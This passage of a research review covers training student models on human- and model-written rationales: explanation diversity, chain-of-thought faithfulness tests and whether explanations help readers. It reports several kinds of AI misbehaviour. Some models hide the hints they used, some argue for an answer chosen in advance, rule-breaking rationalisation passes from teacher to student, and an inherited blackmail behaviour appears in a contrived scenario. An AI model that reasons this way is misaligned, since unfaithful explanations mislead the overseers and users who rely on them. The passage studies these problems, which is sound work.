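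Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, tested which explanations best show how people's opinions divide. They compared human explanations, explanations that a model wrote for a given label, and chains of thought written before any answer. From each chain of thought, they extracted the statements for and against each option. Small judge models then read the explanations and ranked the options from most to least plausible. The researchers compared the rankings with people's using Kendall's tau, which for rankings without ties is:

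tau = (pairs of options in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three labels form three pairs, so a ranking that puts two pairs in the right order scores 1/3. The table gives the average with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. Social IQa asks about social situations, and five people rated how plausible each answer was. CommonsenseQA had the same kind of ratings.

| What the judge read | VariErr | Social IQa | CommonsenseQA |
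|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Human explanations | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Supporting statements from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Supporting statements from QwQ-32B's chains of thought | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The human explanations were clearly best on VariErr, where annotators had written a reason for each label they chose. On the other two datasets, the human text was sparse and often vague feedback on hard questions, and it made the rankings worse. The VariErr result may owe less to people's reasoning than it seems, because the judge can infer how the annotators voted by counting the explanations for each label, for example when three of an item's four explanations support "neutral".

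Chains of thought beat label-conditioned explanations on nearly all measures. A model told to defend an answer can usually produce an argument for it, however implausible the answer. Asked how someone would feel after passing a test they had once failed, R1 compared "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud" before choosing "accomplished". That comparison contains some information about the runners-up that separate defences of the three answers would lack.

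But a model may not use this information much. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), seven reasoning models with 20 to 70 billion parameters answered after reading one another's chains of thought. On one inference dataset, the choice of chain explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 13% of the variation in how well the models ranked the labels. The choice of model reading the chain explained 71% of the variation in ranking. So the chain of thought largely determined the top answer, while the ranking of the other labels depended mainly on the model's existing tendencies. Both studies used only prompting, and fine-tuning could change those tendencies.

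### Whether training produces an average voice

Most training sets have one rationale per item, so the student model never sees two people explain the same item differently. A common worry is that it will learn an average style of explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of explanations argue from what a text leaves out and 30% argue from general knowledge. The student might learn to explain everything the majority's way.

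The loss doesn't require this. If items are assigned to annotators at random and annotator a writes a share wₐ of the explanations, the lowest loss comes from reproducing the whole mixture:

p(rationale | x) = Σ wₐ · p(rationale | x, annotator a)

A student that learned this perfectly would argue from general knowledge in about 30% of its samples. The chance of at least one such argument in ten samples would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The student could still write in an average voice if users saw only its most probable output, or if one teacher had written every rationale, leaving little variety to learn.

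In practice, students seem to lose variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range of outputs across several models and benchmarks. They attribute this partly to students neglecting rare patterns in the training data, which would include a minority's way of reasoning.

Training on few teachers may make the loss of diversity worse. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two fine-tuned versions of a model. The version trained on reasoning from two teachers lost 62% of the original model's diversity, while the other lost 38%, and the two-teacher version lost more on all 15 tasks. However, the two training sets differed in other ways, and after further training both versions were about equally uniform. Some of the lost diversity may also have been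 bad answers. Having only one or two kinds of solution matters little in school mathematics, but on the sentence pair about hunches it would hide a real disagreement.

A model can also have information about how people disagree that its own answers don't reflect. Ni and colleagues estimated the share of annotators who would choose a label in two ways, by asking models for it directly and by sampling the models' own answers ten times. On the items that people disagreed about most, asking directly gave the better estimate in 98% of comparisons. These models had 8 to 70 billion parameters and were only prompted, but the result suggests that a model whose sampled answers are uniform may still have information about minority views.

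To preserve variety, a training set would need several explanations of each item, written by the people who chose the labels. It would also need to keep minority labels and identify each writer with a code. The widely used e-SNLI dataset gives each item a single accepted label and doesn't identify its annotators. VariErr and LiveNLI meet these requirements better, but VariErr has only about 500 items and LiveNLI has only 122.

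In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) fine-tuned Flan-T5-base, a small Google model, on 1,505 explanations from VariErr, written by four annotators. Each training example indicated who had written the explanation, so the model could learn to imitate each annotator separately. Its explanations had an average embedding similarity of 0.51 to 0.53 with those of the annotator it was imitating, depending on the method. Hong and colleagues found about the same similarity between different annotators' explanations of the same item. The model may therefore have been no closer to its annotator than another annotator would have been, though the two studies may have calculated similarity differently. Sarumi and colleagues don't report whether the model's imitations of one annotator were more similar to that person's explanations than to the other three annotators', which would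 directly test whether it had learned to imitate them separately.

A search found no study that trained the same student on human-written and model-written rationales for the same items and compared how human-like its reasoning became. In the nearest, a medical study by Wu and colleagues, the student trained on clinicians' reasons cited more of those reasons than a version trained on model-written reasoning. But the two versions also trained on different cases, and the measure doesn't cover the models' reasoning steps. VariErr is large enough for a small version of the missing test. Researchers could train one copy of a student on the annotators' explanations and another on a teacher's explanations of the same labels, then check which copy's reasons varied in a way closer to the annotators'.

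## Whether the trained model's explanations are faithful

A student model can give the same reasons as a person and still reach its answer in some other way. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a small model to make loan decisions and explain them, and the model rejects an applicant with the explanation that her income is too low for the repayments. If the model would have accepted her on a higher income, the explanation is informative. If it rejects everyone from her postcode whatever they earn, the explanation is unfaithful, even if her income really is too low.

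Faithfulness is also different from correctness. A model that adds 7 and 5, writes 13 and answers 13 has made a mistake, but its explanation is faithful if that sum led to the answer.

### Testing whether the answer follows the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the source of several of the usual tests of faithfulness. In one of its questions, 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own at least one television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to choose, from five options, the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. It wrote that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%, and chose 7.2%.

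The easiest check is whether the reasoning supports the answer, which it does here. But it would also do so if the model had recognised the right option at once and added the calculation for show. To find out, researchers change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer:

1. They cut the reasoning short. The model sees only its first sentence, that 30% own at least one television, and has to answer. If it still chooses 7.2%, it didn't need to write the rest.
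2. They insert a mistake and let the model continue. Lanham and colleagues changed the 24% to 20%. The model went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%, so the mistake changed its answer.
3. They change a step and ask for the answer immediately. If the last line now gives 15.6%, a model that relies on the text will choose 15.6%, and one that works from the question will still choose 7.2%.

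Lanham and colleagues ran the first two tests on a prompted 175-billion-parameter model. In the first test, they cut each piece of reasoning short after each sentence in turn and recorded how often the model's answer matched the one it gave after the full reasoning. The scores below are roughly one minus the average share of matches, so a higher score means the answer depended more on the reasoning.

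| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score, cut short | Score, inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied most on its reasoning on tasks it did badly at without reasoning. Reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the easiest science questions. A gain in accuracy from reasoning isn't a reliable sign of faithfulness. Reasoning hardly improved accuracy on logic questions, yet the model's answers depended on it more for those questions than for any other task except algebra. Smaller models often produced more faithful reasoning than larger ones. This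 is encouraging for small student models, but the models tested had not been trained on rationales as such students are.

Each test can mislead. If cutting the explanation short doesn't change the answer, the model may have done the last step without writing it down. If inserting a mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models are mostly robust to such changes, but that the changes significantly affect how efficiently they reason. A model that corrects a mistake is still using its text, but a test that checks only the final answer would count the unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness.

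A changed answer shows that the text matters, but not that the text mentions everything else that matters. Hint tests check for such omissions by adding a clue to the question, such as an answer that the user favours, and seeing whether the model reports using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, the models reported using it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. All 12 had been trained with reinforcement learning, so a student model trained only to imitate rationales might behave differently.

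### Two definitions of faithfulness

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, use a simple arithmetic task to separate two definitions of faithfulness. Numbers in the task run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so −1 becomes 96. A question, one written step and an answer look like this:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

Under the consistency-based definition, a model is faithful if its step and its answer are both right for every question. The intervention-based definition also requires the answer to follow the step when someone changes it. Suppose the original answer is 96 and someone changes the step to 50 − 19. A model that uses the step now answers 31, but one that works only from the question still answers 96. A reader couldn't have told the two models apart before the change, because both would have written the same thing.

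### The argument from imitation

There is a general reason to doubt that training a student on rationales written by people or teacher models is enough to make its explanations faithful. The rationales give the reasons of whoever wrote them, whether a person or the teacher. The student learns to produce this text, but the loss doesn't require its answer to depend on it. If that's right, the student could become very good at explaining its answers even if the explanations have nothing to do with how it reached them.

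A student model usually trains on explanations written by a person or another model, and these may not reflect even their author's reasoning. Many annotators explain labels that other people chose, and a teacher model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. STaR is a partial exception because its student trains on its own rationales, but choosing them by their final answers doesn't select for faithfulness.

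The premise about the loss is true, as a formula shows. When the rationale r comes before the answer a, the loss has two parts:

L = −log p(r | x) − log p(a | x, r)

If the student can answer from the question x alone, it can minimize the loss on the answer while ignoring the explanation r. In the arithmetic task, which is modulo 97, a model can calculate 96 from the question, 2 × 9 − 19, or from the explanation's intermediate step, 18 − 19. If the training data contains no errors, both methods bring the loss on the answer to zero.

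But a student may depend on its rationale even if the loss doesn't require it to. Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on two million such examples. When the examples contained no errors, the models learned to answer from the written step, and their answers changed when the step changed. The researchers think training favours the simpler of two methods that work equally well, and computing the answer takes one operation from the step 18 − 19 but two from the full question. In a variant with harder questions, the models kept using the step even when the training data contained more errors. Imitation may therefore produce faithful reasoning when the written steps make a hard problem much easier. But in the earlier example about pushing and riding a bicycle, a student might detect the contradiction immediately and rely little on the explanation.

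Errors in the training text can undo this. The researchers replaced numbers in some of the written steps at random but left the answers correct. The models kept using the steps when such errors were rare but stopped when they were too common. In one experiment, 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps contained an error. A model that relied on the steps would get about 10% of the training answers wrong, while one that worked from the questions would get only about 1% wrong. The model used the steps early in training but had stopped using them by the end. Longer fine-tuning could therefore make a student less faithful as its loss falls.

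These were tiny models doing artificial arithmetic, and errors in real rationales aren't random. Still, when researchers check only the final answer, they let through rationales with a wrong step and a right answer, like the flawed solutions that Chandra and colleagues found. Who writes the rationales could therefore affect faithfulness indirectly, through how often the steps are wrong. Careful people might do better than an unchecked teacher model, but careless annotators might do worse than a teacher model whose steps someone has checked.

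### Whether writing the rationale first solves the problem

Having the student write its rationale before the label only partly answers the argument, because the label may already be determined before the student starts writing. Lanham and colleagues' model also reasoned before answering, but its reasoning almost never changed its answer on the easy science questions.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found signs of the same problem inside models. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for motivated reasoning, in which a model argues for the hinted option without mentioning the hint. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning could predict whether it would reason this way. This suggests that the model was leaning towards its answer before it began to explain, though it doesn't prove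 that the answer was already fixed.

Training on a teacher's reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model's explanations less faithful. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's medical explanations, then cut its reasoning short after each step and measured the probabilities of the four answer options. Before any reasoning, the probability of the model's answer was 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the trained one. The trained model also settled on its answer later, after an average of 1.69 steps instead of 1.35. It seems to have relied more on its reasoning than the original did.

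The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps determine the answer rather than only justifying one chosen in advance. That seems right, but the student wrote about seven steps on average, so much of its text apparently came after the answer had settled. The researchers didn't report inserting mistakes into the reasoning, which would show whether the content of particular steps affected the answer.

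### Better answers with less accurate reasoning

As noted earlier, the medical student's answers improved while more of its steps contained factual errors. In this May 2026 study, the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2 and the test was 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The judge model, Kimi-K2.6, looked at one step at a time, together with the question and the correct answer, and marked the step correct, wrong or uncertain. Its instructions were to ignore tone and fluency. The error rate leaves out the uncertain steps:

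error rate = wrong steps / (wrong steps + correct steps)

The table shows what happened to several students. The accuracy figures use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Student | Teacher | Accuracy before and after | Step errors before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.7% → 84.4% | 30.6% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 74.7% → 78.8% | 30.6% → 41.1% |
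| Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.9% → 86.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |

Five of the six students became more accurate but made more mistakes in their reasoning. Filtering by the final answer wouldn't have solved this, because the main student's reasoning error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on the 784 questions it got right both before and after training. In a blind check of 150 steps, the clinician found errors in 27.4% of the original student's steps, 40.7% of the trained student's and 2.4% of the teacher's. The clinician's figures are lower than the judge model's, so the increase is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

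The student could improve its answers without learning much medicine because the right option was often already among its likely answers. Training turned 159 wrong majority answers into right ones, and in 123 of those cases the right answer had been the student's second choice. But the steps in which it proposed or compared diagnoses became the least reliable, with errors rising from 31.1% to 61.8%. Mistral was much weaker to begin with, and it seems to have learned medical knowledge it lacked from the teacher's text.

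The increase doesn't seem to be general. On a set of school science questions with short explanations, the error rate fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.6%. Jiang and colleagues think the danger is greatest when the answer is only a letter but the explanation contains many claims that can't be confirmed from the letter.

None of this shows that the student became less faithful. If it relied on a false claim about a disease to reach its answer, stating that claim was faithful. A hospital would still want to know about the errors, and a test of faithfulness alone wouldn't reveal them.

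### Rationales written to fit a known label

A student model trained on many label-conditioned rationales may learn to pick an answer first and then justify it. The teacher model writes these rationales after being given the label, so it sometimes has to justify an answer it wouldn't have chosen. For example, researchers might tell the teacher that people found an advertisement persuasive and ask it to explain why, even though it would have rated the advertisement unpersuasive.

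Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, checked whether seeing people's verdicts changed the rationales that teacher models wrote. The task was to decide whether an image persuades people to do something, such as make coffee at home. Four teachers with 15 to 72 billion parameters wrote rationales after seeing people's verdicts, and students with four to seven billion parameters trained on them. The teachers also judged images and explained their own verdicts without seeing people's verdicts. The two kinds of rationale had an average embedding similarity of 91.6%.

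This evidence is weaker than it seems because the comparison covers only images that the teachers judged correctly on their own. A teacher is most likely to invent reasons when its own answer would have differed from the label, and the comparison leaves out those cases. Hong and colleagues' results also suggest that embedding similarity can be high for explanations that support opposite answers.

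The researchers also edited the images to weaken the evidence each rationale cited. The teacher became less confident in its verdict in 74.5% of cases, compared with 53.5% after irrelevant edits. The rationales therefore often cited evidence that affected the teacher's confidence, but this test, too, used only images the teacher had judged correctly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the rationales justify verdicts after the fact.

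They ran a similar test on the students. For an image I, an edited version I′, a message m and the student's original verdict v, they calculated:

change = log p(v | I, m) − log p(v | I′, m)

A rationale passed if the change was positive, meaning the student had lost confidence when its cited evidence became weaker. The researchers called this sensitivity. They also had GPT-5 judge whether each rationale supported the verdict, which they called consistency.

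Training on the teachers' rationales raised consistency by about 9 points on average, but sensitivity was lower than in untrained students that also wrote a rationale first. In one training run, sensitivity fell from 88.5% to 74.6% for the Qwen student but rose from 63.2% to 69.4% for the Gemma student. Overall, the verdicts agreed better with the rationales but didn't depend more on the evidence in them. The measure is imperfect, since people judged only about three-quarters of the edits successful.

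The students were highly consistent because every training rationale argued for the label that followed it, so they learned to produce matching pairs. Some of their rationales may also have given the verdict at the start. Two printed excerpts begin with "The image fails to", and if the full texts began that way too, the student had effectively answered before giving any reasons.

Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of rationale only in the teachers' own texts, so their comparison doesn't show whether students trained on rationales written without the label would have been more faithful. Rationales that people write knowing the label may need the same comparison.

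### Training the rationale and answer to agree

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoPeD, a method meant to stop students from ignoring their rationales. A teacher writes a correct and an incorrect rationale for each question, and the student trains on two tasks. In the first, it writes the correct rationale, states that it is right and then answers. In the second, it sees the incorrect rationale, labeled as wrong, and has to write the correct one.

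The method also gives more weight to training examples in which the rationale seems to support the answer. If the rationale has a loss of Lᵣ and the answer a loss of Lₐ, the weight is proportional to:

exp( −(Lᵣ + Lₐ + |Lᵣ − Lₐ|) / τ )

Here τ controls how strongly the weights differ. The last term should penalise a mismatch between the rationale and the answer, but the formula is simpler than it looks. Two numbers plus the gap between them always add up to twice the larger number:

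Lᵣ + Lₐ + |Lᵣ − Lₐ| = 2 · max(Lᵣ, Lₐ)

If the rationale's loss is 1.0, the example gets the same weight whether the answer's loss is 0.1 or 0.9. The formula therefore gives more weight to examples in which both parts are easy to predict, whether or not the rationale supports the answer. A student model can also predict an answer easily from the question alone.

CoPeD raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks to 69.8%, compared with 58.5% after ordinary training on rationales. The researchers also report that faithfulness rose from 74.2% to 81.2%, but they measured it with a consistency test, asking two language models whether each rationale supported the student's answer. The two models' scores also differed considerably, at 80.5% and 67.9% for the student with ordinary training.

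A more direct approach would be to train on altered rationales paired with answers changed to match, so that a student model that ignored the rationales would get the answers wrong. This might reduce accuracy: SCOTT, a 2023 method that adds counterfactual examples to make rationales and answers more consistent, reached only 43.1% accuracy in Xie and colleagues' comparison.

### Learning to rationalise from a teacher

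A student may also copy a teacher's habit of finding excuses for what it wants to do. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, tested this in November 2026. One teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B that other training had taught to prefer gambles, and it sometimes made up reasons for choosing them. The other was the original Qwen3.5-9B. Each wrote reasoning and answers for three datasets:

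- choices between a gamble and a guaranteed outcome, where either was allowed
- similar choices where a rule required the guaranteed outcome
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% choices with that rule

Koghuashvili then trained six copies of Qwen3.5-9B on one dataset each. Students of the gambling teacher could learn to rationalise breaking the rule, even when their training data contained no rule to break and so no excuses for breaking one. Koghuashvili found the same kind of transfer with students based on Gemma 4 12B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The teacher had been trained to have an unusually strong bias, so the experiment shows that rationalising can spread this way, but not that it often does.

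Removing the bad examples may not be enough to stop a model from picking up unwanted behaviours from its teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. Two of these, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario, came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the behaviour, but dropping the prompts didn't.

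Human-written rationales may have one advantage here, because they can't pass on the hidden habits of a particular teacher model. But people also rationalise decisions they have already made. The students in both studies learned from models, so the results don't show whether a student would learn to rationalise from people's explanations.

### Comparing the two sources directly

None of these studies trained the same student on human-written and model-written rationales for the same task and then tested whether its answers followed its reasoning. The experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could repeat Ren and colleagues' training of Mistral-7B on human-written and GPT-4-written solutions to school mathematics problems, have each student solve new problems, and change one number in each solution before asking for the answer. The main measure would be:

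follow rate = answers that match the changed number / all changed solutions

Researchers would also need to reword some steps without changing their meaning, since an answer that changes after such a rewording shows instability rather than reliance on the reasoning. GPT-4's solutions are longer and may state the same result more than once, which would help the student model recover from a change. Altering only the last calculation and every later mention of its result would make the comparison fairer.

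Two more groups of student models could train on GPT-4's solutions, one on solutions written after seeing the correct answer and the other on solutions written without it. Comparing them would directly test how label-conditioning affects students. Researchers should also record how many steps are wrong in each training set. If Wang and colleagues' results carry over to real students, training on wrong steps followed by right answers should lower the follow rate, whether a human or a model wrote them. A second task, such as natural language inference, would show what happens when students can often answer without reasoning, which is where their explanations are most likely to be unfaithful.

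## Whether the explanations help the people who read them

A faithful explanation may not help the person reading it. If a model rejects a loan applicant because of forty small adjustments to a risk score, a complete list might not help a loan officer judge the case, and a short account of the two largest adjustments might help more.

A reader may want to answer a question better than they could alone, notice when the model is wrong, or predict how it will answer the next question. An explanation can help with one of these and make another harder. For example, a clear argument for a wrong answer shows which answer the model favors, but it may also lead the reader to abandon the right one.

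*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about whether 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. According to a model's rationale, Atkins has recorded with 50 Cent and is known as "a hard worker and a good friend". The correct answer is no, because Atkins is the rapper Ja Rule, whose feud with 50 Cent is famous. Someone who didn't know about the feud might well rate this rationale highly for clarity and then answer yes.

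### Answering before and after

Joshi and colleagues had five people answer each question, read a model's rationale and answer again, and they used the majority answer. They called a rationale useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one. If the answer was right both times, they called the rationale's usefulness unclear.

The table shows the results for StrategyQA. The two T5 students were trained on reasoning steps that people had written for the dataset, and GPT-3 had six worked examples in its prompt. The last column is the total of the two groups of questions that readers got right in the end.

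| Model | Model's own accuracy | Readers wrong, then right | Readers wrong after reading | Readers right both times | Readers right after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 60.0% | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% | 74.2% |
| T5-3B, 3 billion | 56.7% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% | 64.8% |
| T5-Large, 0.8 billion | 67.0% | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% | 55.9% |

T5-Large was the most accurate model, but readers did worst with its rationales. They got 55.9% of the questions right, and would have got 67.0% by copying the model's answers. With GPT-3's rationales, readers scored 14 percentage points higher than GPT-3, so they must have correctly answered some questions that it got wrong. On OpenBookQA, only 15% to 16% of each model's rationales were useful, and more than half left readers with a wrong answer.

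Even the useful rationales may not have taught readers much, because anyone who abandons a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question lands on the right one. One rationale in the useful group concerns whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It dates the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but readers still correctly answered yes. Of the pairs of properties the researchers examined, good grammar combined with giving away the answer raised the odds of a right answer the most.

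The researchers asked readers related questions to test whether they had learned something they could reuse. For example, one rationale explains that the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland because the Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disneyland covers 85. A reader who understood it should also know that the Kremlin isn't bigger than Disneyland. Useful rationales improved answers to the related questions, while rationales that had left readers with the wrong answer to the original question often made those answers worse.

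The dataset's human-written rationales helped readers more than any model's did. This may be only because the human-written ones always supported the right answer, while a model's rationale supported whatever the model had predicted, even when that was wrong.

Joshi and colleagues also tried to train T5-Large to write more helpful rationales. Asking people about every attempt would have taken too long, so they used other small models in place of human readers and rewarded rationales that helped those models answer related questions. The share of useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that left people with the wrong answer fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. On 458 test questions, those changes amount to about 9 and 18 questions. T5-Large's own accuracy fell by two points.

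### Ratings from readers

Most of the later studies asked people to rate explanations instead of testing what readers could do with them. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of training T5 students on CommonsenseQA. The researchers told a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model which answer to explain, and it wrote all the rationales.

The first student model trained on the two-task format. The second had counterfactual training, in which it also learned to answer wrongly when given an explanation the teacher had written for a wrong answer. The third combined the two methods, and so did the fourth, but with rationales the teacher had criticised and rewritten. The researchers then had 117 people each rate 12 explanations for plausibility, clarity, completeness, satisfaction and contrastiveness, which is how well an explanation justifies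 one answer over the others.

The table gives each method's accuracy in points above counterfactual training, for students with 220 and 770 million parameters. The ratings are estimates from the researchers' regression.

| Training | Accuracy, 220 million | Accuracy, 770 million | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Baseline | Baseline | 4.04 |
| Two tasks | +12.7 | +6.2 | 4.18 |
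| Both methods | +7.9 | +6.5 | 4.15 |
| Both methods, revised rationales | +10.3 | +4.3 | 4.32 |

Only the worst method ranked the same by accuracy and by explanation ratings. The student with the best-rated explanations was not the most accurate at either size, and revising the rationales lowered the larger student's accuracy by 2.2 points. The differences in rating were small. On contrastiveness, where the gap was widest, an explanation from the best-rated student would be rated higher than one from the worst-rated student about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

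The revised rationales were longer than the originals, but the length of a student's explanation didn't predict its rating, so readers probably weren't just rewarding length. However, they saw only explanations of correct answers, so a student's ratings would have been no lower if its explanations of wrong answers were just as persuasive.

### Human-written and GPT-3-written explanations

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025), Yang, Glockner and colleagues came closer to comparing the two sources. They trained some students on e-SNLI's human-written explanations and others on e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations by GPT-3. They then tested the students on 19 unfamiliar datasets covering natural language inference, fact-checking and finding unsupported statements in summaries.

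In the study, 468 crowd workers judged whether explanations that 13 of the students wrote for three of these datasets justified the correct label. Their answers ranged from "no" (0) to "yes" (1). The table pairs students that had the same base model and amount of training data. It includes F1 scores, averaged over all 19 datasets, where the study reports them for both sources.

| Student and training examples | Rating, human-written | Rating, GPT-3-written | F1, human-written | F1, GPT-3-written |
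|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, 64 per label | 0.679 | 0.631 | | |
| T5-Large, whole dataset | 0.678 | 0.653 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 per label | 0.643 | 0.639 | 55.7 | 63.2 |
| OLMo-7B, whole dataset | 0.408 | 0.656 | | |

Students trained on human-written explanations got slightly higher ratings in three of the four pairs. With 120 rated explanations per student, gaps this small could be due to chance. In the fourth pair, the student trained on model-written explanations got much higher ratings. The researchers suspect this happened because OLMo lost some of its earlier abilities during long training on e-SNLI. Training on e-FEVER generally produced better labels.

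Neither result can be attributed to who wrote the explanations, because the datasets also differ in subject and length. e-SNLI is about everyday scenes and averages 38 words per training example, including the input, while e-FEVER is about factual claims and averages 118. The workers also saw only explanations of correct answers, so these ratings can't show whether either kind of student would help a reader catch mistakes.

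Yang and colleagues also report that students with more accurate labels tend to write better explanations. They base this on an automatic score from a model that was given the correct label. An explanation for a wrong answer will tend to score badly because it contradicts that label, but a reader who doesn't know the label can't judge the explanation that way.

### A panel of five

Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, studied predictions from tables of data, such as whether a loan applicant will default. The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, received the correct label, similar past cases and statistics about the whole dataset. It then wrote a rationale under fixed headings. The student, Gemma 3-12B, learned to write such rationales from the applicant's details alone.

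Five people with at least a master's-level background in computer science rated explanations of 100 cases from each of four datasets. On the loan data, they gave explanations from the student trained with the new method an average of 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness in making a decision. Explanations from a version trained on the same teacher's free-form rationales averaged 3.6, and those from the untrained model averaged 2.4. On every dataset, the new method scored 0.6 to 0.9 points higher than training on free-form rationales.

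Such a consistent lead suggests that these five people preferred the structured explanations. But if all five rated every explanation, one person giving a 5 instead of a 3 moves the average by 0.4. The researchers also don't report how closely the raters agreed. The raters weren't loan officers and didn't have to make any decisions.

The student's F1 on the loan data was 25.7, so it missed about three-quarters of the real defaults, was wrong about three-quarters of the applicants it predicted would default, or both. The best conventional method scored only 29.8, so the task is very hard. A usefulness rating of 4.3 for such a model is weak evidence that a bank would make better loans with its help.

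One of the student's explanations shows how a reader could overestimate the evidence. It cites the fact that 77.8% of defaulters had submitted a certain document, compared with 70.4% of other applicants, and treats the document as a sign of risk. About 8.07% of all applicants in the dataset defaulted, so for those who submitted the document the probability is:

p(default | document) = 0.778 × 0.0807 / (0.778 × 0.0807 + 0.704 × 0.9193) ≈ 8.8%

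The statistic is relevant, but alone it raises the risk by less than a percentage point. A reader who doesn't know the base rate might give it far more weight.

A model wrote all the training rationales, so the study doesn't compare human-written explanations with model-written ones. It also can't separate the effect of the explanations' content from the effect of their form. On the loan data, the student's explanations averaged 2,318 tokens and the untrained model's averaged 709. The fixed headings probably helped with the raters' separate score for structure.

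### The same reasoning in different words

Style can make a large difference even when the reasoning comes from one source. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had DeepSeek's R1 answer questions about which events in a person's life overlapped. GPT-4o-mini then wrote summaries and explanations of R1's long reasoning. For comparison, a program filled in short, correct traces that named the type of overlap and the relevant fact. The researchers showed each kind of text to 25 people and trained four student models on each.

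| Text | Helped the reader understand the answer (out of 5) | Mental demand (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| R1's own reasoning | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanation of R1's reasoning | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Short traces from the program | 4.86 | 2.31 |

R1's own reasoning produced the most accurate student in three of the four cases, even though readers liked it least. The program's short traces got the best ratings but produced the least accurate students. GPT-4o-mini wrote its summaries from R1's reasoning, so the 1.22-point gap between the two must come mostly from length, organisation and wording. A developer could therefore train a student on long reasoning and show users summaries, but would need to check that the summaries match the reasoning.

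Students can also learn to put irrelevant reasons before correct answers. The researchers trained some on traces that cited the wrong facts but ended in the right answer. One question was where else a man had worked while employed at a university in 1965 and 1966. A one-billion-parameter Llama student cited his job at an air force college in 1959 before correctly answering the History Museum of Armenia, so a reader who checked the reason would have had good grounds to reject a correct answer.

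High ratings may not mean that readers understand the model. When Bhambri and colleagues asked people whether they could anticipate the next steps in the reasoning, even R1's text averaged 3.48 out of 5. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a related ability directly by asking participants which step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. On questions where participants mostly agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time. People who can't tell which steps mattered will probably struggle to predict what the model would do if the facts of a case changed.

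### Explanations passed between models

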